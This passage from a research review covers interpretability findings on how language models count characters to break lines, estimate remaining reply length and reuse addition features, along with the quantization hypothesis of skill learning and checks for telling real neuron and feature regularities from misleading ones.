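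Ordinary training barely changed the helix, however. The share of variance that an ideal helix explains rose only from 69 to 73 percent, compared with 93 percent after training on the shape. Most of the improvement from ordinary training must have come from something other than a more regular helix. The improvement was largest after only one to three lines of text, where the error fell from 32.9 to 6.8 characters, so the model may have become better at estimating the width from so few lines.

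### How the curve forms during training

All of these experiments examine fully trained models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines in artificial text. The model abruptly began to break lines accurately, and an ordered curve for the character count appeared at the same time.

Removing the count's dimensions early in training had no effect. As the curve approached its final form, removing them increasingly raised the loss and made the model less likely to predict newlines. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because two things can appear together without one depending on the other.

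Chaudhari describes the change as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat but slopes down in some direction, like a mountain pass. Training makes little progress near such a point and then speeds up. The changes to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and the loss surface briefly curved downwards in one direction, which are both signs of such an escape. The change also came later when the initial weights were smaller.

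The artificial text had one fixed width, so the model could learn where to break lines without inferring the width from earlier lines. The study therefore shows how a count can form, but not how a model learns to compare the count with a changing limit.

### Other ordered quantities

If a counting curve is a general solution, it should appear for other quantities too. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looks for one in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The quantities tested are bracket depth, Python indentation, table row and column, and a number's order of magnitude.

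The results were mixed. For table columns and bracket depths, a single dimension captured more than 90 percent of the variation between the average activations. Indentation generally needed two or three dimensions, table rows one to four, and number size four or five. The values for number size did not lie in a clear order.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that a simple curve forms when the current token already reveals the quantity. But bracket depth is a doubtful example, because a closing bracket looks the same at any depth. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 differed clearly. The single dimension may therefore mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. A probe for bracket depth scored at least 99 percent on its training data but only 53 to 57 percent on new text.

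They also measured how much each attention head rearranges the values when it turns them into queries. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after this step, so a head that preserves all the relative distances scores zero. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen but no more than 0.33 in either Gemma model, although probes decoded the indentation equally well in all three. Qwen's strongest heads for indentation kept the levels largely in order, while its strongest heads for number size scrambled the values.

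No head was among the top 20 for all four kinds of task in any model, and any two tasks shared at most eight of their top 20 heads. This counts against a single general set of heads for ordered quantities. But the score doesn't measure whether a head compares a quantity with a limit, as the boundary heads do, and the researchers did not test how these heads affect the models' output.

### How much of a reply is left

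A reply to an open question usually has no set length to count down to, but the model's activations still contain an estimate of how much is left. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets, from counting tasks to school mathematics and trivia.

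At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's average error on the ordinary-language datasets was 57 to 88 percent of the error from always guessing the median. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, a simple regression using only the prompt's length and word frequencies achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

A probe that reads the activations at every token can revise its estimate of how many tokens are left as the reply develops. On the same problems, guessing the median gave an average error of 70 tokens. Taking the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracting one for each token written gave an error of 44, and the probe that read every token gave 37. This probe beat the subtraction method by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

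The probe's estimate also rose when the model changed course. In Qwen3-4B's answers, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The model may be predicting that more work remains, or the probe may have learned to add tokens whenever "Wait" appears. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

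The tests across datasets are the most direct evidence on whether there is a common countdown signal. Probes trained on ordinary language did better than the median guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 combinations, but probes trained on counting never did so on ordinary language in 22 attempts. When a model counts down from 300, a probe can tell how many numbers are left by reading the last one the model wrote, which doesn't help with a trivia question. So the failure doesn't rule out a shared signal, but it does show that a probe trained on one task may not measure the same thing in another.

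Adding the probe's direction to layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average reply from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. At layer 8, an addition meant to lengthen replies shortened them. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the results for three layers and did not try random directions for comparison. They also say that being able to control length this way doesn't prove that the model normally uses the estimate. They did not examine which heads produce the estimate, so its connection with the countdown heads is unknown.

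### Addition inside tables and citations

Reuse is clearer for addition. An attribution graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two parallel paths that together give 95. One estimates the sum, using a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The last-digit feature is also active in texts that contain no sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In another table, a column of costs rose from $26,880 to $35,820.

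The feature also helps the model date journal articles. If the journal *Polymer* publishes one volume a year and volume 1 appeared in 1960, then volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Few people reading a citation to volume 36 would notice the addition, but a model can use the pattern to predict the next token.

An intervention confirmed that the feature affects the predicted year. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 = 18. The feature acts mainly through later features that represent the sum, so the model can also use the sum as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but in this context they also contribute to the computation of 27.

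Llama-3.1-8B also reuses its addition neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues located the inputs and the result separately for each of these tasks and for plain addition, and found that the same MLP combined the two inputs every time. The two models may add in related ways, because a last-digit feature and a circle with period 10 both repeat every ten numbers.

The evidence for a common countdown mechanism is less direct. Activations from Llama-3.1-70B can't simply be moved into Haiku, so researchers have to compare how the two models work. The curves alone are weak evidence, because both the packing argument of Gurnee and colleagues and the theory based on text statistics predict rippled curves for many ordered quantities. More specific evidence is that both models store a length at the token that ends a line or string, align it with the current position, and use several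 heads with overlapping ranges. Researchers have also found the curve in the smaller open models and shown that line breaking depends on it in Llama-3.1-8B, but they haven't yet identified the heads that make the comparison.

Dunefsky and colleagues patched lengths between sentence prompts and between base64 prompts, but compared the different kinds of text only by the similarity of their keys. A stricter test in Llama-3.1-70B would be to patch the activations at "-word" in a request for a 12-word sentence into the closing backticks of a base64 prompt. If the countdown heads treat both as the same kind of length, the next string should end at the number of characters given by the conversion rate.

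## Why are these regularities hard to predict?

Language models can learn to break lines at the right width and to date a journal article from its volume number. Someone who had never looked inside a model, and who guessed what it had learned by listing the tasks people give it, such as translation, arithmetic and answering questions, would probably miss both.

### Traces of how documents were made

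Training text is full of traces of the software and conventions that produced it. Gurnee and colleagues mention source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings as places where a model meets limits on line width. The writer of an email usually doesn't choose where the lines end, so someone interested in what the email means has no reason to think about line width. If a scanned article was printed in a typeface whose letters differ in width, its lines broke at a physical width, not at a number of characters. The researchers point out that a model could try to infer this and count pixels, but they don't report that Claude 3.5 Haiku does so.

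A less obvious consequence of wrapping is that when a line ends early, the next word must have been too long for the space left. The first line of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, ends at character 34. A space and a five-letter word would have fitted, so the next line has to begin with a word of at least six letters. This rules out "the", "and" and most other common words. Haiku has a family of features that represent how much room was left on the previous line, and they help it predict the word after the newline. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a reader could easily dismiss these as generic newline features.

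### Units and skills that people overlook

Some patterns exist only in the tokens, like the rule about digits in base64 text. Tokens can also complicate a pattern that is simple on the page. Haiku's vocabulary includes markers that take up no space, such as one showing that the next word begins with a capital letter. If "Aluminum" doesn't fit on the line, the newline has to come before this marker, even though the marker itself would fit. Some of Haiku's line-breaking features respond in these cases.

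People also rarely think of line breaking as a skill. Someone writing a birthday card can see when the line is full and hardly notices deciding to start a new one. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that come up naturally in training text, even if those tasks have little theoretical interest. They suspect the mechanism in Haiku was so clear because the model performs the task so well.

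### The first attempt to explain line breaking

The same researchers also had difficulty explaining line breaking after they had chosen it as their subject. They first tried using only probes and patching, without looking at an attribution graph, partly to test whether sparse features are useful. They made little progress, and afterwards they identified three things they had not known.

Researchers studying how a language model tracks its position in a line did not know which quantity to look for. Some of their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The fraction of the line already used would be another mixture. It is 0.5 at character 20 of a 40-character line and also at character 50 of a 100-character line. A model that stores the count and the width separately needn't have similar activations at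 these two points. A probe for the fraction could therefore do badly, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't track lines at all.

The researchers also did not know where to look, because they hadn't expected the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens. Someone who searched for it at the word before a line break would be looking in the wrong place, and patching that word would leave the stored width unchanged.

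Finally, the researchers did not know what form the quantity would take in the activations. They began with one-dimensional linear probes, which look for a single direction along which a quantity grows steadily. Such a probe explains 98.5 percent of the variance in the character count, but this figure, the R², doesn't measure how much of the count's effect on the activations lies along the probe's direction.

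A probe can recover a count perfectly from a small part of the model's representation. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 lie on a coil that makes several complete turns, with a radius of 13 and a height of n/10 at count n. A probe that multiplies the height by ten gives every count exactly, so its R² is 1. Yet the height accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation between the points, and the circular part accounts for the rest. A researcher who saw only the R² might conclude that the model stores the count as a single number. In Haiku this would be a serious mistake, because the boundary heads compare the count with the width by rotating the curve.

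Sparse features were a better starting point, but the researchers found dozens that seemed related to newlines or wrapped text, and they could not tell how these differed by reading the strongest examples. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the features on synthetic text with controlled line widths.

Wrapping the same prose at different widths helps distinguish a feature that responds 50 to 55 characters into a line from one that responds when 5 to 10 characters remain. If every line is 60 characters wide, both respond at the same places. If every line is 100 characters wide, the first still responds at 50 to 55, while the second moves to 90 to 95.

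Gurnee and colleagues think they probably could not have reached such a clear account without the sparse features. This is only their view of their own project, and another team might have tried curved representations sooner, since Yedidia had described the helix in GPT-2's position vectors in 2023. But that would have helped only with working out the form of the count, not with finding the width at the newlines.

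### Predictions that came true

Some regularities were easier to anticipate. Karpathy and colleagues called it "a simple exercise" to write weights by hand for a memory cell that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks, but they didn't assume that training would produce such weights. Their experiment showed that it could. It also revealed a surprising pattern that nobody had derived from the equations. The gates in the first layer were rarely fully open or fully closed, unlike those in the other layers. The researchers struggled to explain this, even though it occurred in all their models.

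Researchers have correctly predicted some aspects of a representation's form, such as ringing. Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the line-breaking study, predicted similar ripples before Gorton observed them in Inception v1, an image-recognition network. The ripples appeared in features that detect curves at different orientations. Orientation, like a character count, is a continuous quantity that many overlapping features cover, and the packing argument applies regardless of which quantity it is. The same argument implies that ringing should grow stronger as a representation becomes more precise. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Haiku's first few layers, where the character count becomes sharper from one layer to the next. After finding one boundary head, they also correctly inferred that there had to be more.

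In each of these cases of form, the researchers already knew that the network represented a continuous quantity or had already found one of the heads. The packing argument also isn't a reliable guide to every quantity in every model. In Haiku, the row and column numbers of Markdown tables lie on rippled curves like the seam of a baseball, but Bassi and Tomar found that a single dimension captured most of the variation for table columns in three smaller open models. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tables, but someone who had seen only Haiku would probably have guessed wrong about the others.

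### Forecasting from the training text

Michaud and colleagues proposed a more general basis for prediction, which they call the quantization hypothesis. They suppose that what a model learns consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that the model either has a quantum or doesn't. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most useful first. If each quantum helps equally whenever it applies, the order depends only on how often it applies. They further suppose that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum helps on a share of tokens

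pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If learning a quantum takes τ relevant examples, a model will learn it once the training text has about τ/pₖ tokens. With τ at 1,000, for example, a skill that helps on one token in 10,000 would need 10 million tokens, and one that helps on one token in a million would need a billion.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help a model predict the training text. This seems feasible for wrapped lines, because a program could search the text for passages whose lines all break near the same width.

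*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* describes its assumption that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, called quanta, as probably its riskiest. When Pythia models of different sizes were compared, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than dropping once. Several quanta could be helping with the same token, but the paper acknowledges that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run for each size.

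They also treated quanta as independent, although some skills probably depend on others. Their measurements are too rough to confirm the power law. The sizes of their gradient clusters fell with an exponent of about −1.24, rather than the expected −1.08, and they estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Later work bears on each of these doubts. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden learning beneath smooth loss curves. They split each change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions in which the weights moved:

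change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss along a direction) × (movement along it)

One method corrects for curvature and then groups tokens whose loss along a direction changes in a similar way over time. In a small model trained to add three-digit numbers, it found a group in which 97 percent of the tokens involved carrying a digit, compared with at most 51 percent when tokens were grouped by their ordinary loss curves. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, it found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

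This shows that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes, but not that all learning is sudden. The changes appeared along directions the method had selected, and the Wikipedia model's ordinary loss curves showed sudden changes only very early in training. Because the method doesn't require a list of skills, it should be useful for finding unexpected ones. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues based their automatic labels only on the predicted token and the three tokens before it, so the labels could not identify a skill that depends on the length of the whole line.

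The order of learning depends on frequency in artificial tasks. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks of equal complexity, each depending on two particular bits of a random string. The network tended to learn the more common tasks earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that it always learned the more common task first.

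For tasks that differ in complexity, they derived a more general rule:

learning time ∝ κ/p

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For instance, x⁸ is easier to learn for a network that can already square a number, because it can square three times. If one skill has ten times the κ of another but is needed in one example in 500 rather than one in 1,000, it would take five times as long to learn.

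Frequency can also affect how a network learns a skill. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues used composite tasks that could build on simpler ones. When the composite tasks appeared in training about as often as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by a more direct route. The researchers have not yet tested their framework on natural language. Their rule would also be difficult to apply to line breaking, because estimating κ requires knowing which simpler skills the model builds on, and the study of Haiku was largely an attempt to discover those skills.

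Even the frequency of skills in general is hard to measure. *Physics of Skill Learning*, a 2025 paper that Michaud also co-wrote, reports that rarer skills tend to come later in simple settings. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how to divide language modelling into skills, let alone how often each one occurs. They tried using high loss as a sign that a skill was rare, but some tokens keep a high loss throughout training because they are noise.

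Real language models provide better evidence that skills emerge in a regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The average rank correlation between the orders was 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, so if one model learns a task early, another probably will too. Models learned copying first, and they learned to change the case of letters before they learned to translate.

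Composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", also usually emerged no earlier than their components (54 of 76 cases). In 19 cases, the composite task came before one component, and in three it came before both. The agreement between models was much weaker when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct how accuracy on a composite task had changed during training, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. But they used activations from prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method works only for a task that some version of the model can already do. The researchers had also thought of the tasks in advance.

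The most precise forecast concerns induction heads, which copy earlier sequences. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before these heads appear is roughly

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and the number of parameters, from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference.

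Whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text and how reliable those repetitions are. The heads did not form with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues have linked a sequential regularity in text to the mechanism that uses it, which is close to the kind of link expected under the quantization hypothesis. However, they already knew what induction heads do and had a standard score for detecting them.

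### What a model learns and how it represents it

Once someone has named a regularity, it seems fairly easy to predict that a model will learn it. If the pattern is common, helps with prediction and is within the model's capacity, the model will usually learn it, as happened with quotation marks, repeated sequences and line widths. It is harder to predict exactly when, and nobody has a method for listing all the regularities in a body of text before training. The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 don't provide such a list, because they start with a known mechanism or a chosen set of tasks. The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues finds skills only as training proceeds.

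Predicting how a model will represent a regularity is harder, even after someone has named it. Researchers studying line breaking knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and still looked for the wrong quantities in the wrong form. Anyone could have predicted that a model would learn the order of the months, and a circle is a natural guess for how it would arrange them. But Llama-3.1-8B adds months using ordinary addition, not the rotation that a circle would suggest.

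These cases may exaggerate the difficulty, because researchers are more likely to write about a surprise than about a correct guess. In a fairer test, researchers would record their predictions before inspecting a model. For line breaking, they could have predicted whether the model would learn it, at which tokens it would store the line width, and how many dimensions the character count would occupy. The evidence so far suggests that most would have been right about the first and wrong about the other two.

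## How can a real regularity be told from a misleading one?

Nobody can list a model's regularities in advance, so researchers have to recognise them in what the model's parts respond to, and they can easily see patterns that mean little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that probes, sparse dictionaries and even causal experiments can yield equally plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

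### Top examples that share a pattern by accident

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used an older language model to turn each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in the model's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear label that did not fit the others.

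The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. The patterns among top examples were therefore real, but they were not evidence that the model used the direction to represent anything.

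This happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text occupies its own region of the space, so what those sentences have in common can differ between collections. Similarly, the people who live furthest north-east in a country may share an accent because they are mostly neighbours, not because north-east stands for that accent. The people furthest north-east in another country would have a different accent.

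Examining sentences across the whole range of activations is a better test. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each word appeared in each group. For neuron 275, the word "quick" became steadily rarer from the lowest group to the highest. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily only 2 times in 120, but within a single collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs rose or fell steadily. About 1.6 percent, or roughly 11,000 pairs, did so in the same direction in all four collections, where chance would produce almost none. So BERT does have directions with a stable meaning, but reading only the ten sentences with the highest activations is a poor way to find them.

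The whole range matters even more for a neuron that tracks position. If its activation climbs steadily along each line, its top examples will all lie near the right-hand margin, and a reader might label it "end of line". A plot of its average activation at each character count would show the climb. T-Tech ranked features by how much this average varied rather than by how well it fitted a straight line, because many features rise and then fall. A feature that peaks halfway along the line and falls off equally on both sides has no linear correlation with position.

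Researchers need several kinds of text here too, because in poems that capitalise the first word of every line, a neuron that responds to capital letters would look like one that responds to the start of a line.

### Labels that cover too much or too little

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, the researchers collected sentences containing something the explanation covers, and other sentences in which the neuron fires. They then calculated two shares:

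precision = covered texts where the neuron fires / all covered texts

recall = covered texts where the neuron fires / all texts where the neuron fires

The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. This means that, on average, the neurons did not fire on about a third of the texts that fit their labels, and half of the texts on which they did fire fell outside the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, fired for 1959 but not for 2003. Such labels could easily mislead anyone looking for the mechanism behind ordered series.

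Suppose a neuron is labeled "numbers" but fires on list prefixes. A 1,000-token test text contains 100 numbers, 20 of which begin a list item. It also contains five lettered prefixes, such as "(b)". The neuron fires at all 25 prefixes and nowhere else. The table compares four labels, and its last column gives the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are.

| Label | Tokens covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
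|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 1,000 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Numbers | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Numbers that begin a list item | 20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| List prefixes | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the neuron's ten highest activations were all on numbered prefixes, a reader who checked only those would find that the label "numbers" fits every one, and would miss the 80 numbers on which the neuron doesn't activate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that checking only top examples measures only recall, which can't penalise a label for being too broad. Precision alone can't penalise a label for being too narrow.

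The choice of text also affects the result. In an instruction manual with the same 25 prefixes but only five other numbers, the label "numbers" would have a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.80, although neither the neuron nor the label has changed. A test therefore needs many cases where the rival labels make different predictions.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations by starting with a correct set of labels and making it too narrow or too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. But correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, as was done in the GPT-4 study.

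*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives an example of why. The GPT-4 score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random passages include one is about 0.5 percent, so the mistake will nearly always go unnoticed.

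The researchers also tested whether neurons with a given label affect the model's answers. They had GPT-2 complete sentences that depend on a concept, such as a comparison of two years, and replaced the neurons' activations with those from a different sentence. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had no more effect than random ones. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen for how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens.

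A label can also correctly describe the passages where a feature fires but mislead readers about how reliably it fires. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. Most features fired on most of the new passages. But of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 percent of the passages that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that did.

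This test is less suitable for sequential regularities. Tian and colleagues cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the activation and excluded features that no longer fired on the shortened text. In a long line, the cut would often remove the previous newline, so the test would probably exclude a feature that tracks position in the line.

### Heads with the right pattern and little effect

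Researchers often select attention heads by where they attend, then assume that these heads produce the model's behavior on the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a June 2026 study by Yongzhong Xu, tested this assumption in three models with about a billion active parameters each. One task was to continue 118 short sequences of days, months, ranks or numbers.

Successor heads, which turn an item into the next one in a sequence, should attend mainly to the latest item. Xu chose the five heads in each model that scored highest on a measure of this pattern and replaced their outputs with averages. For comparison, he did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

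| Model | Accuracy before | Change without the chosen heads | Change without random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38 | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −81 | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −2 | −21 ± 32 |

The random draws in the last column weaken the results for Pythia and OLMo, which would otherwise look like clear successes. In Pythia, the random draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of one, so a loss of 38 is unremarkable. In OLMo, accuracy fell to zero, but all five heads were in the first layer, where removing almost any five does severe damage. Xu considers the extra loss in OLMo real, though it is only about 1.3 standard deviations beyond the average random draw.

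In OLMoE, the head with the highest score gave 95 percent of its attention to the latest item, yet removing all five chosen heads made almost no difference. Removing eight heads that attend to the previous token reduced performance by 58 points, so OLMoE needs those heads to continue a series, but they may only deliver information that other components use. Removing them also had the largest effect of any group in two of the other three tasks, so they are unlikely to be specific to ordered series.

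These results don't refute the earlier work on successor heads, which selected heads by their output rather than their attention. Xu's measure didn't even reliably select the intended attention pattern. Pythia's top head gave 91 percent of its attention to the previous token and only 7 percent to the latest one.

Heads can also interfere with a task. In another test, Pythia read where two people live and then had to name one person's city. Removing five heads that attended to the correct city raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent, though four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text. Xu suggests that what they added to the stream competed with the answer. This was the study's only clear case of interference.

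A test that counts only correct answers can miss a real effect. When OLMoE had to choose between two names, removing one group of attention heads barely changed its accuracy but cut the correct name's average score lead from 3.95 to 0.95. Across four tasks and three models, no two combinations of task and model had the same main cause with a similar effect, so a circuit found in one model is only a hypothesis about other models.

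### Features that come from the dictionary

A sparse dictionary always returns features, even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label the features and scored the labels. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random models.

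In a random network, a token starts from the same vector each time it appears, so a dictionary can find a feature for it and a labeller can describe that feature correctly. When the researchers gave tokens a new random vector at every appearance, the scores fell to about chance. Features in random networks also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

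A researcher who finds position features in a trained model should check whether a randomised copy has them too. Random attention heads still average over the tokens available to them, and this average can carry some information about position. The check is therefore needed even when a feature is clearly not tied to one token, such as one that responds to any word about 40 characters into a line.

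Dictionaries can also miss features that exist. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of dictionary explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. The features they recovered were mainly the most common ones. This is mildly reassuring for the character count because it is active nearly all the time, although the artificial features were separate directions rather than points on a curve.

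Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These scored about as well as normal dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still left up to 36 percent of its squared length free to change. Good results on the usual scores are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary has found real regularities, though this doesn't mean that trained dictionaries learn nothing.

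The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their features. For a smaller dictionary on Pythia-160M, the share was 42 percent. Some features without a counterpart still had convincing labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty that Bricken and colleagues used agreed more closely.

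Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other dictionaries (stable features) or in almost none (unstable features). Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire.

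Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, one person might locate places on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and south-east. Both describe the same map, even though none of their axes match. So if a feature doesn't reappear with a new seed, it is worth checking whether the region around it does.

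A curve like the one for the character count seems especially open to this problem, since a dictionary could divide it anywhere. Dictionaries of different sizes yielded consistent count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although some researchers had suggested that larger dictionaries might divide such a curve ever more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the features may be consistent because the start of the line anchors the first ones.

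That comparison covers one quantity in one model, and it varied the size of the dictionary, not the seed. The curve also appears in the average activations at each count, which don't depend on a dictionary, and this is better evidence that it belongs to the model.

### Five checks on a suspected regularity

One of the labels for neuron 237 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small was "Repeating prefixes of list items". To test this label, a researcher could start with synthetic text in which the rival labels imply different responses. Changing one property at a time shows which one the neuron responds to. But synthetic lists may lack something that ordinary lists have, so the result needs confirming on real documents. The result also can't show whether the model uses the neuron.

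The next step is to compare neuron 237 with a baseline of random directions or random neurons. If many of them distinguish list prefixes equally well, neuron 237 is not special. The baseline has to match the neuron in other respects that affect the result, such as its layer and how often it fires. Even a large difference from the baseline shows only that the neuron is unusual, not that its label is correct.

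Ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron. If it does, the loss should rise where the model has to continue a list and stay about the same elsewhere. Researchers saw this kind of selective rise at newlines when they removed Haiku's character count. If the loss rises everywhere, the ablation has probably done general damage. If it doesn't rise at all, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other components may be doing the same job. Small effects are easier to see when researchers measure the probability of the right token, not just whether it is the model's top prediction.

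Substituting a chosen value is a more specific test. At the first item of a list, where nothing has repeated yet, the researcher could give the neuron the value it usually has at the third item. If the model uses the neuron as a sign that a list is under way, another item should become more likely. If the neuron is thought to represent a count, the researcher can predict an exact number, which the model is unlikely to produce by accident. A failure would be less informative with one neuron, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour. A success wouldn't prove the label is complete, because the substituted value may also carry information that usually accompanies what the label describes.

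Researchers disagree about how far such substitutions can mislead. Makelov and others argued in 2023 that replacing only part of an activation, along directions chosen by training, can create an illusion of understanding. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that even good explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and others' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and others trained and evaluated the method.

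Finally, before running a test, the researcher should write down a prediction for a kind of text that was not used to form the explanation. The study of Haiku did something similar when it used how the counting heads behave in code to find that "@@" would disrupt a line break in prose. For neuron 237, the text might be a recipe whose steps all begin with "Then", where the rival label about numbers and punctuation implies that the neuron will not fire. A prediction for "4." in a numbered list would be much less useful, because both labels imply that the neuron will fire.
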